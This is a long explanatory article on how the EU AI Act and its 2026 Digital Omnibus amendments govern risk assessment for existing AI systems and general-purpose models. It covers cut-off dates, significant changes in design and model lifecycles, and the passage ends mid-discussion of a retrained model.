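# Risk assessment of existing AI models under the EU AI Act: what is required, and how the rules differ for general-purpose models

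## What does the EU AI Act regulate, and who has to assess risk?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern finished products that use AI, and they get stricter as the possible harm grows. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* list four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices outright. High-risk products must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight before they go on sale. Products such as chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is free of obligations, and the Commission estimated while preparing its proposal that this would be 85% of AI systems.

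The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules. Legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which is largely why the Act contains two quite different duties to assess risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk products. Legislators passed it because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were behind schedule, which made compliance more costly than expected.

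### Models and systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. The European Commission, citing recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, explains that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a large language model is an AI model. If a software firm buys access to it from the developer and adds a page where recruiters upload CVs, written instructions describing a good applicant, and a screen that shows the ranking, the resulting hiring tool is an AI system.

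The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission regards a typical agent as a system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models can both apply.

The line between a model and a system is less clear than the hiring example suggests. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of models are sparse and often rely on definitions of systems. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system is the model plus other components, including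 an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, a firm that retrains the language model on past hiring decisions has changed the model, while a firm that only rewrites the instructions has changed the system but not the model.

That proposal has no legal force, but it is a sensible working rule, and regulators have run into the problem. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the product, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained in the model.

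### Providers, deployers and the EU market

A company's duties depend on its role. *Article 3* of the Act defines a *provider* as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

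So the developer is the provider of the language model, the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and an employer who buys the tool is its deployer. The software firm is also a "downstream provider" because it builds a model into its product. One company can hold several roles. For example, a bank that builds a hiring tool for its own personnel department is both its provider and its deployer.

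*Placing on the market* means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The date when this happens determines whether the system or model counts as an existing one. Recital 97 of the Act (in the Future of Life Institute's online edition) lists several ways to supply a general-purpose model: a software library, a download, a physical copy, or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

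According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service, even if it never offers the model separately. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use in the EU. Models used only for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a company that runs a model with systemic risk in the EU only for its own staff may already have placed it on the market.

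The Act applies to every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*). It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A vendor in Toronto that scores applicants for an employer in Lyon is therefore covered, even if the software stays in Canada. This output rule applies only to systems, so a general-purpose model from abroad is covered only if its provider has placed it on the EU market.

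The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

### Article 9 and Article 55

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess its risks. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment or education, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the software firm with the hiring tool must assess its risks.

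The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the firm to run a risk management process for the whole life of the product. The firm must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against them, and revise its conclusions based on what it learns after release. It must also test the product before release against metrics set in advance, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

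Article 55 applies to the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour
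- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition applies to both assessments, but they have different starting points. Article 9 starts from the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but they can leave aside any risk that neither better design nor better technical information could reasonably reduce. Under these rules, the software firm has to find out whether its tool ranks women below equally qualified men, but not whether the language model inside could write malware.

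A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense, because the Act defines the term only for systems. Article 55 instead starts from what the model can do. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build.

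Both assessments cover safety and fundamental rights, so a provider cannot always tell from the type of harm which one applies. For example, if a language model in a hiring tool marks down CVs with foreign-sounding names, that risk falls under Article 9. If hundreds of firms build on the same model, the harm also spreads at scale, but it still fits the definition of systemic risk poorly. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can have the same bias. The definition does fit the risk that a model could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid well.

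If the hiring tool runs on a model with systemic risk, both assessments are required: the developer must assess the model, and the software firm must assess the tool. The software firm will usually know little about how the developer trained and tested the model, so the Act requires the developer to give downstream providers documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, also requires the supplier of a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs.

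Deployers have neither of these duties, but Article 27 requires some of them to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system.

### Models and systems outside both groups

The Act imposes no general duty to assess the risks of a model that is not part of a high-risk system and does not carry systemic risk. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists risk assessment only for models with systemic risk, and *Article 53*, which contains the duties of all general-purpose providers, does not require it. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, but recording these results does not require the provider to judge whether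 a risk is acceptable. The provider of a specialised model, such as one that only transcribes speech, has no duties for the model itself under these rules. The Act covers such a model through the system that contains it.

A provider may conclude that its system falls in an Annex III area but is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must then document that assessment before release, and recital 22 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that national authorities should be able to ask for it. Other laws can require an assessment where the AI Act does not. The EU's data protection regulation has its own impact assessment, and the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess their risks.

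The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to every AI system, and the European Commission confirms that this is so whenever the system was released. They cover nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth, added by the Digital Omnibus, takes effect in December 2026 and concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It can apply to a provider who never intended such a use if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the safeguards are inadequate. The provider of an image generator can hardly know whether its product is legal without testing for this kind of misuse, so the prohibition works as a narrow duty to assess risk, although the Act does not call it one.

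### Which documents bind, and which only help

Providers work with four kinds of document. In descending order of legal force:

1. The Regulation itself is binding law throughout the EU. Its recitals help courts to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.
2. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Nobody has to follow them. A provider who does gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities start from the assumption that it complies with the obligations the standard covers. For high-risk systems the Commission gave the work to two bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The standards were due in 2025, and Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, expected them no earlier than mid-2026.
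3. Commission guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with them. But the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a provider who departs from its guidelines should expect an argument.
4. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary set of commitments on how to comply. Whether a company has the duty in the first place is a question for the Act and, in practice, for the guidelines.

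Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, although several papers on the Act claim that it does. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only harmonised standards carry that presumption. Until such a standard exists, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker. In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's legislators wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, they removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Both articles still contain the phrase "approved code of practice", which, given recital 41, presumably means a code that the Commission has found adequate.

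The difference matters when someone questions an assessment. If a provider has a presumption of conformity, the authority has to explain why following the standard was not enough, or show that the provider did not follow it. Following the Code only gives a provider a recognised way to present its case, and the Commission can still conclude that its measures fell short of Article 55. A provider can stay out of the Code without breaching the Act, but it then has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Anyone writing a systemic-risk assessment would therefore benefit from checking it against the wording of Article 55 as well as the Code.

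## When do the rules reach models and systems that are already in use?

Many AI models and systems in use in the EU went on the market before the rules for them began to apply. Article 113 of the Act sets the date each part starts to apply, and Article 111 sets out how the Act treats products already on the market by then. The Digital Omnibus changed both articles in July 2026.

Under Article 111, providers do not have to assess high-risk systems under Article 9 if the systems were on the market before their cut-off date, unless the design changes significantly. For most of these systems, the exemption never expires. However, providers must bring general-purpose models that were on the market before their own cut-off date into compliance by 2 August 2027, even if the models have not changed.

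The table follows the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Two dates are marked "probably" because a phrase in Article 111(2) is unclear.

| Kind of product | Existing if on the EU market before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system in an Annex III area, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (probably) | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date |
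| High-risk system in an Annex I product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (probably) | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The cut-off for its class, as above | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI component of a large EU database (Annex X) | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| System that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output by 2 December 2026 |

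A product that reaches the market on or after its cut-off date gets no extra time.

### General-purpose models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released since then must comply from the day of release, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the whole chapter. By that date, the provider of a model released in 2024, for example, needs the documentation required for every general-purpose model and, if the model carries systemic risk, the Article 55 assessment. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

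This can produce odd results when one product combines a model and a system. Suppose a developer released a language model with systemic risk in 2024, a software firm built a hiring tool on it in 2025, and neither the model nor the tool has changed since. The developer must have assessed the model by August 2027, but if the software firm sells only to private employers, it never has to check whether its tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

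In the Omnibus, the legislators gave no reason for this difference. The reason may be partly practical, because companies keep building new products on old models. A firm that launches a high-risk system in 2028 using a model from 2024 needs the model developer's documentation for its own assessment, and an exemption for old models would leave the firm without it.

### High-risk systems

Article 111(2) exempts the *operators* of an existing high-risk system from all of the Act except the prohibitions in Article 5. Operators include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The software firm therefore needs no risk management process or conformity assessment, and the employers who use its tool are exempt from the deployers' duties. Data protection and equality law still apply. Recital 178 of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* prints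 with the article, encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying early, but does not require it.

Systems intended for public authorities are the exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The 2030 date is in both the old and new wording shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, although the law firm Cooley lists it as a deadline that the Omnibus moved from 2026. The deadline applies only to existing systems, because it appears in a paragraph about them, so a hiring tool for town councils released in 2029 must comply from launch. Cooley's description of it as an extended deadline for public-sector systems in general is too broad.

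Whether the 2030 deadline applies depends on whom the provider intends the system for. If the software firm sells the same version of its tool to town councils and private companies, it will presumably have to bring that version into compliance by 2030, which will also benefit the private customers. The firm could avoid extending compliance to private customers by selling them a separate version.

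The August 2028 cut-off matters for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Article 9 does not apply directly to AI in cars or aircraft, and since the Omnibus it does not apply directly to AI in machinery either. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

### EU databases and synthetic content

Annex X lists the laws behind the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records. One of these databases is the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people. If an AI component of one of the databases was on the market before 2 August 2027, it must comply with the Act by the end of 2030. Until then, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account in its regular evaluations of each database.

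Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial, but it does not require them to assess risk. Providers have had to do this from the start for systems launched on or after 2 August 2026, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains, and had until 2 December 2026 for older ones. The Commission had proposed a deadline of February 2027 for older systems, but the legislators cut the extra time from six months to four. Article 111 gives existing systems no extra time for the other duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

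### The first unit of a "type and model"

Under Article 111(2), the deciding date is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market or into service, according to recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus. EU product rules normally apply to each unit separately, so a medical scanner sold in 2031 would have to meet the rules in force in 2031. But if a manufacturer sells the first scanner of a new design in June 2028 and builds a thousand more over the next five years, Article 111(2) treats them all as having the June 2028 date, provided the design stays the same.

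"Model" here means a product model, as in a model of car, not an AI model. The exemption therefore covers future sales as well as products already in use.

The recital also requires the first unit to have been on the market "lawfully", a condition missing from the article. It is unclear which laws this refers to. If the first version of a hiring tool broke data protection law, an authority could argue that the exemption never applied.

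The rule is easier to apply to goods that leave a factory one at a time than to a hiring tool that runs on the software firm's servers and opens in an employer's browser. Recital 12, on the new prohibitions, mentions providers who keep control of a system through a platform or web interface, so the legislators knew about such products, but recital 39 has no similar passage.

Each customer's account could count as a unit, or the whole service could count as a single unit that the firm put on the market once. The result is the same either way if the tool hasn't changed. If the first employer got access in January 2027, an employer who signs up in 2030 gets an existing system. Internal testing would not count as that first access, but a free pilot with one employer probably would.

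If the manufacturer redesigns its scanner, the old ones in hospitals stay as they were and keep their exemption. An online tool, however, usually has only one current version, and an update reaches every customer at once. If that update is a significant change in design, no exempt version is left, and the firm has to comply for its old customers as well as its new ones. It could keep the old version running too, but that is expensive. It is also unclear whether a tool retrained on one customer's past hiring decisions is still the same "type and model".

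The firm may also have to prove what its tool looked like on the cut-off date, which is hard for software that changes every week. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte from before the Omnibus became law, recommends recording the design in advance. The record should include the kinds of data used, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds, business purposes, technical setup and training methods. For an online tool, it would also make sense to archive a working copy.

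### Which date is "the date of application of Chapter III"?

Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III contains the rules on high-risk systems, and it has no single date of application. Article 113 leads to four:

- 2 August 2025 for Section 4, on the bodies that carry out and oversee conformity assessments
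- 2 August 2026 for Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and registration, which Article 113 does not list and which therefore follows the Act's general start date
- 2 December 2027 for Sections 1 to 3 as they apply to Annex III systems
- 2 August 2028 for Sections 1 to 3 as they apply to Annex I systems

Sections 1 to 3 contain the classification rules, the requirements (including Article 9) and the duties of providers and deployers.

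If a software firm launches a hiring tool in January 2027 and the cut-off is 2 December 2027, the tool counts as an existing system. The firm then has to carry out an Article 9 assessment only if it significantly changes the tool's design on or after the cut-off date.

If the cut-off is 2 August 2026, the tool launched too late to be exempt. The firm would have no Article 9 duties at launch, because those rules would not yet apply to anyone, but it would have to comply from 2 December 2027, eleven months later, even if the tool had not changed. A cut-off of 2 August 2025 would have the same result for this tool. It would also remove the exemption from systems launched between August 2025 and August 2026, which the original Act protected, and nothing in the recitals suggests that the legislators wanted that.

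A cut-off of 2 August 2028, when the last part of the chapter starts to apply, would exempt the tool, but it would also exempt a hiring tool launched in March 2028, three months after Article 9 began to apply to hiring tools. The December 2027 date would have almost no effect on new products for eight months, so this reading can hardly be right for Annex III systems.

The recitals support 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for a hiring tool. Recital 39 describes existing systems as those on the market before "the relevant provisions" of the Act apply. For a hiring tool, those provisions are Sections 1 to 3, because the firm has no Article 9 duty until they apply. Recital 40 gives separate start dates for these sections, one for Annex III systems and one for Annex I systems. Read together, the two recitals set the cut-off for each class of system on the day its main duties begin.

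The history of the text also supports this. The old Article 111(2) had a fixed date of 2 August 2026, which the legislators would have had little reason to replace if they had wanted to keep it. An earlier version of the new wording, in the Council of the European Union's February draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), referred to the date of application of "Chapter III and corresponding obligations". This tied the cut-off more clearly to the duties for the system in question. The final text lacks the last three words, but Recital 39 hardly changed between the draft and the final version, so the deletion was probably only editorial.

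There is some case for an August 2026 cut-off. The original Act also used 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for Annex I products, although their main duties began a year later, so a gap between the two dates is not absurd in itself. In May 2026, before the final text was published, Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Grandfathering Gap* (2026) warned that the Omnibus might delay the duties without moving the cut-off, and that companies launching between the two dates might get no exemption. The final wording makes this much less likely.

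Law firms that have read the final text mostly treat the question as settled. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for Annex III systems and mentions no doubt, and the table in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows the date for existing systems moving with the new deadline. They are very probably right, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 would be sensible to keep its test results and design records, because if a court chose the earlier date, it would need them for an assessment that was already overdue.

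### Does the later cut-off reward launching early?

On the likely reading, a hiring tool that gets its first customer on 1 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. If it gets its first customer a day later, it needs a full risk management process. The original Act had a similar cutoff in August 2026, but the Omnibus gave companies another 16 months to release systems before the cutoff.

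For Annex I products, the cut-off for exemption moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028, so manufacturers of medical devices gained two more years to launch exempt products. Most summaries understate this change. Cooley, for example, describes a delay of 12 months, which is correct for the duties but not for the cut-off.

Critics noticed the problem while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu, a compliance website. Daily AI Bites, a business news site, suggested that companies with systems ready for release consider launching sooner to secure the exemption. The site described this as lawful, which it is. Its suggestion is evidence that advisers saw the incentive, but not that companies have acted on it.

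The most authoritative criticism came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their joint opinion of January 2026 expressed concern about postponing core rules while AI was developing so quickly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They understood the proposal as moving the cut-off to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. They had objected to the exemption itself in 2021, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, so their complaint was about more than the new date. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", in the words of a summary by Romania's data protection authority (dataprotection.ro).

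In recital 40, the legislators justified the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were late, which would have made keeping the August 2026 date too costly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million.

These are good reasons for starting the duties later, but weaker ones for moving the cut-off. The legislators could have left the cut-off at August 2026 and given everyone who launched after it until December 2027 to comply. Companies would have had the same time to wait for the standards, and fewer systems would have escaped the rules permanently. The legislators wrote in recital 39 only that they wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems already on the market.

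A fair argument for the later cut-off is that a firm launching in January 2027 has no finished standards to design for. It would have to rework a finished product within months of the standards appearing, which can cost far more than building to them from the start. But general-purpose providers face much the same problem with their older models, and the Act sets a deadline for them instead of exempting them.

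The Commission also argued that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither which systems the Act regulates nor what it requires of them. But the proposal moved the cut-off later, so systems launched in the additional months can stay outside the high-risk rules if they remain unchanged. People who apply for jobs or loans through those systems will not get the protection that the original Act would have given them. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it said there were no policy options to compare, although keeping the old cut-off was an option.

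The legislators removed another weakness of the Commission's version, its movable start date. The duties would have started six months (for Annex III systems) or twelve months (for Annex I systems) after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or other support were available, and no later than the current dates. The EDPB and EDPS doubted that this gave companies enough legal certainty. Since the cut-off depends on the same date, companies would also not have known how long they could still launch exempt systems. Fixed dates solve that problem, but they also make it easy to plan a launch just before the deadline.

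The exemption is useful for a credit-scoring system that a bank leaves unchanged for years. It is much less useful to a firm whose hiring tool runs on another company's language model, because developers regularly retire old models. When that happens, the firm has to move the tool to a new model and may lose the exemption, even if it didn't want to change anything.

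## How much can an existing model or system change before it is treated as new?

Whether the hiring tool keeps its exemption when it moves to a new language model depends on the meaning of "significant changes in their designs" in Article 111(2), which the Act does not define. The Act does define a similar term, *substantial modification*, for high-risk systems that have already passed a conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before release. For general-purpose models, the Act has no test of when a changed model becomes a new one. The Commission's guidelines provide a test, which is much more lenient toward the original developer than toward anyone else who changes the model.

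### Are "significant change" and "substantial modification" the same test?

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed intended purpose. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment.

Under recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change should be understood as "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2) but did not change that recital, so an authority will probably start from the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23). However, that definition fits existing systems badly.

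The main difficulty in applying the definition of "substantial modification" is that an existing system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. In that case, no assessment could have foreseen a change, and there is no established compliance that a change could affect. Read literally, the definition could cover every update or none. The sensible solution is to compare the changed system with the one on sale at the cut-off date and ask whether the change would affect compliance with the high-risk requirements if they applied.

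It is also unclear whether a change of purpose counts, because Article 111(2) mentions only design. Suppose the software firm leaves its code alone but starts advertising the tool for choosing which employees to promote. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), sales material helps define a system's intended purpose, so the new advertising can change the purpose without changing the design. Recital 177 covers changes in "design or intended purpose", but a recital cannot add words to an article. A similar exemption for older devices in the EU's Medical Device Regulation mentions both design and purpose, so the firm could argue that the AI Act's legislators left purpose out deliberately. That argument is reasonable, but the firm would be relying on a drafting gap to sell its tool for a use that nobody has assessed.

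Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, as printed on EUR-Lex, is also inconsistent. It lets providers keep selling an existing system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but then requires them to comply after "any significant change". The second phrase must be the right one, because the article itself uses the word "significant". Under the first, a change as small as moving a button could end the exemption.

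### Where is the line for ordinary updates?

Substantial modification is an old idea in EU product law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com supported or advised on, traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. Roughly, a change is substantial if it creates a hazard or a level of risk that the original risk assessment did not cover, and the product therefore needs new safeguards. Software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

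By that standard, a security patch leaves the hiring tool's exemption intact, and a new feature that scores video interviews ends it. CERRE also describes several harder cases:

- An employer starts using a tool built for entry-level shop jobs on all its vacancies.
- The HR department retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
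- The HR department lowers the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provided.

Using the lower score is hardly a change in design, because the vendor built that setting for customers to adjust, even though it could change who gets an interview more than a new algorithm would. Retraining is harder to judge. If the tool has always been retrained, the firm can argue that retraining is part of the design, but that argument is much less convincing if the tool now ranks women lower than it did on the cut-off date.

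A series of minor changes can also amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that authorities could check for this periodically, although it worries about the extra work for companies. For existing systems, Article 111(2) arguably already requires a cumulative assessment. Its test is whether the system has changed significantly "as from that date", so the firm should compare the current version with the one from the cut-off date, not with the previous version.

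*Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission promised them for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, together with guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. CERRE still called them forthcoming in June, and they do not seem to have been published by late November 2026.

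Until they do, companies can use guidance from other product laws. CERRE recommends the EU guidance on software changes in medical devices, which has a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. CERRE cites it to help interpret the definition of substantial modification, but it is even more relevant to Article 111(2) because it covers when an older device loses its transitional exemption.

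The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines "substantial modification" in almost the same way as the AI Act. A draft of the Commission's guidance on it tells manufacturers to ask whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. The Commission has published guidance on the law, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The draft's method can also be used for hiring tools, but its security criteria don't help decide how much a change in bias matters.

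### Planned changes and systems that keep learning

A provider that carries out a conformity assessment can use it to clear future changes in advance. For example, a firm launching a hiring tool in 2028 could state that it will retrain the tool every three months, what data it will use, and how much accuracy may change for each group of applicants. Retraining within those limits is then not a substantial modification.

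Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release, which Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The provider must have determined the changes in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. A broad first assessment therefore saves work later, but the provider has to test every change it wants to cover.

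The provider of an existing system has no such assessment, but it could document before the cut-off date how it retrains the system and within what limits. This record would be good evidence that retraining was part of the original design, though it would not be a conformity assessment. The argument is stronger for a system that learns on its own, because its behaviour changes while its design stays the same. It weakens as the behaviour drifts, since at some point the system poses risks that it did not pose at the cut-off date.

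A system can also get worse without changing. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm uses those scores to set how closely it monitors patients afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its scores, as planned. The second vendor tested its alarm on the old scores, so the alarm may now miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither vendor has substantially modified its product. If the alarm is an existing system, it would presumably stay exempt, because its design has not changed.

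### Replacing the underlying model

Replacing the hiring tool's language model is very probably a significant change in design. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so make a system new. A new language model can alter how the tool ranks applicants much more than a new operating system would.

CERRE treats the question as open, but it is discussing systems that have had a conformity assessment, whose providers may have planned for the swap. An exempt firm has to argue that the swap makes no significant difference. Its best evidence would be a test showing that both versions rank the same few thousand CVs almost identically, with no new gaps between men and women or between ethnic groups. That result is plausible for a minor upgrade from the same developer, but less so for a switch to another company's model.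 Running the comparison would also complete a good part of the testing that Article 9 requires.

A firm that uses a model through an API could lose its exemption because of an update it did not make. The developer can update the model without changing its name, and the exemption in Article 111(2) depends on whether the system has changed significantly, regardless of who changed it. If the developer offers fixed versions, the firm can avoid this problem by using one until the developer retires it.

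If the exemption ends, recital 39 requires full compliance, including a conformity assessment, and mentions no extra time. The firm should therefore finish the assessment before it releases the change. Under the Blue Guide, providers do not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect, but this only helps a firm with usable results from earlier tests.

Trying the new version on live customers first is also risky. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an authority could treat a trial that sends some users to an updated version as either research or deployment of the modified system. Article 60 allows regulated testing of high-risk systems on real users, with registration and informed consent.

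### When a change makes someone else the provider

Customers and resellers change systems too. Under Article 25(1), another company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

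An employer that adds video scoring to a purchased hiring tool becomes the provider of the modified version. The original provider must give the employer information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Since the Omnibus, authorities can fine companies that breach this duty. However, according to CERRE, the Act does not seem to require the employer to tell the original provider about the modification.

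Article 25 does not mention existing systems, so its effect on them depends on Article 111(2). A reseller that puts its own name on an exempt tool without changing the design probably stays exempt, because the exemption covers all operators. If one employer adds video scoring to the tool, only that employer's version should lose the exemption.

An ordinary system that becomes high-risk after the cut-off date does not get the exemption for existing high-risk systems. For example, if a company builds a general chatbot from 2025 into a CV filter in 2029, the filter is not exempt. The chatbot was on the market before the cut-off date, but it was not a high-risk system then.

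It is harder to tell when a general chatbot has acquired a high-risk purpose. Staff in an HR department might use one to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees while still ranking the candidates themselves, and CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes their employer a provider. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose, but an AI agent might start screening applicants as one step in a larger task without anyone having decided to use it for that.

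### How long is a general-purpose model the same model?

Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model's *lifecycle* begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a large amount of data that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or somebody else does on the provider's behalf, is treated as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

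The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and mitigating that risk, more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Later training also counts towards the model's total compute, so a model that started below the 10^25 threshold can cross it years after release.

Paragraph 109 applies this concept to models released before 2 August 2025. The European Commission says their extra time to comply, until August 2027, covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle".

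Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* concludes that a new large pre-training run creates a new model. Under Article 111(3), however, the deadline depends on when the model reached the EU market, regardless of when that run took place. A model that finished pre-training in spring 2025 but was released a few days after the cut-off therefore gets no extra time.

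### Does a new version on an old base keep the 2027 deadline?

Suppose a developer released a language model with systemic risk in March 2025. In 2026 it trains the same base model much further and sells the result under a new name. The new version can write working attacks on computer networks, which the first could not. On one view, the new version is a new model and its Article 55 assessment was due on release, while on the other it is still the 2025 model and the developer has until August 2027.

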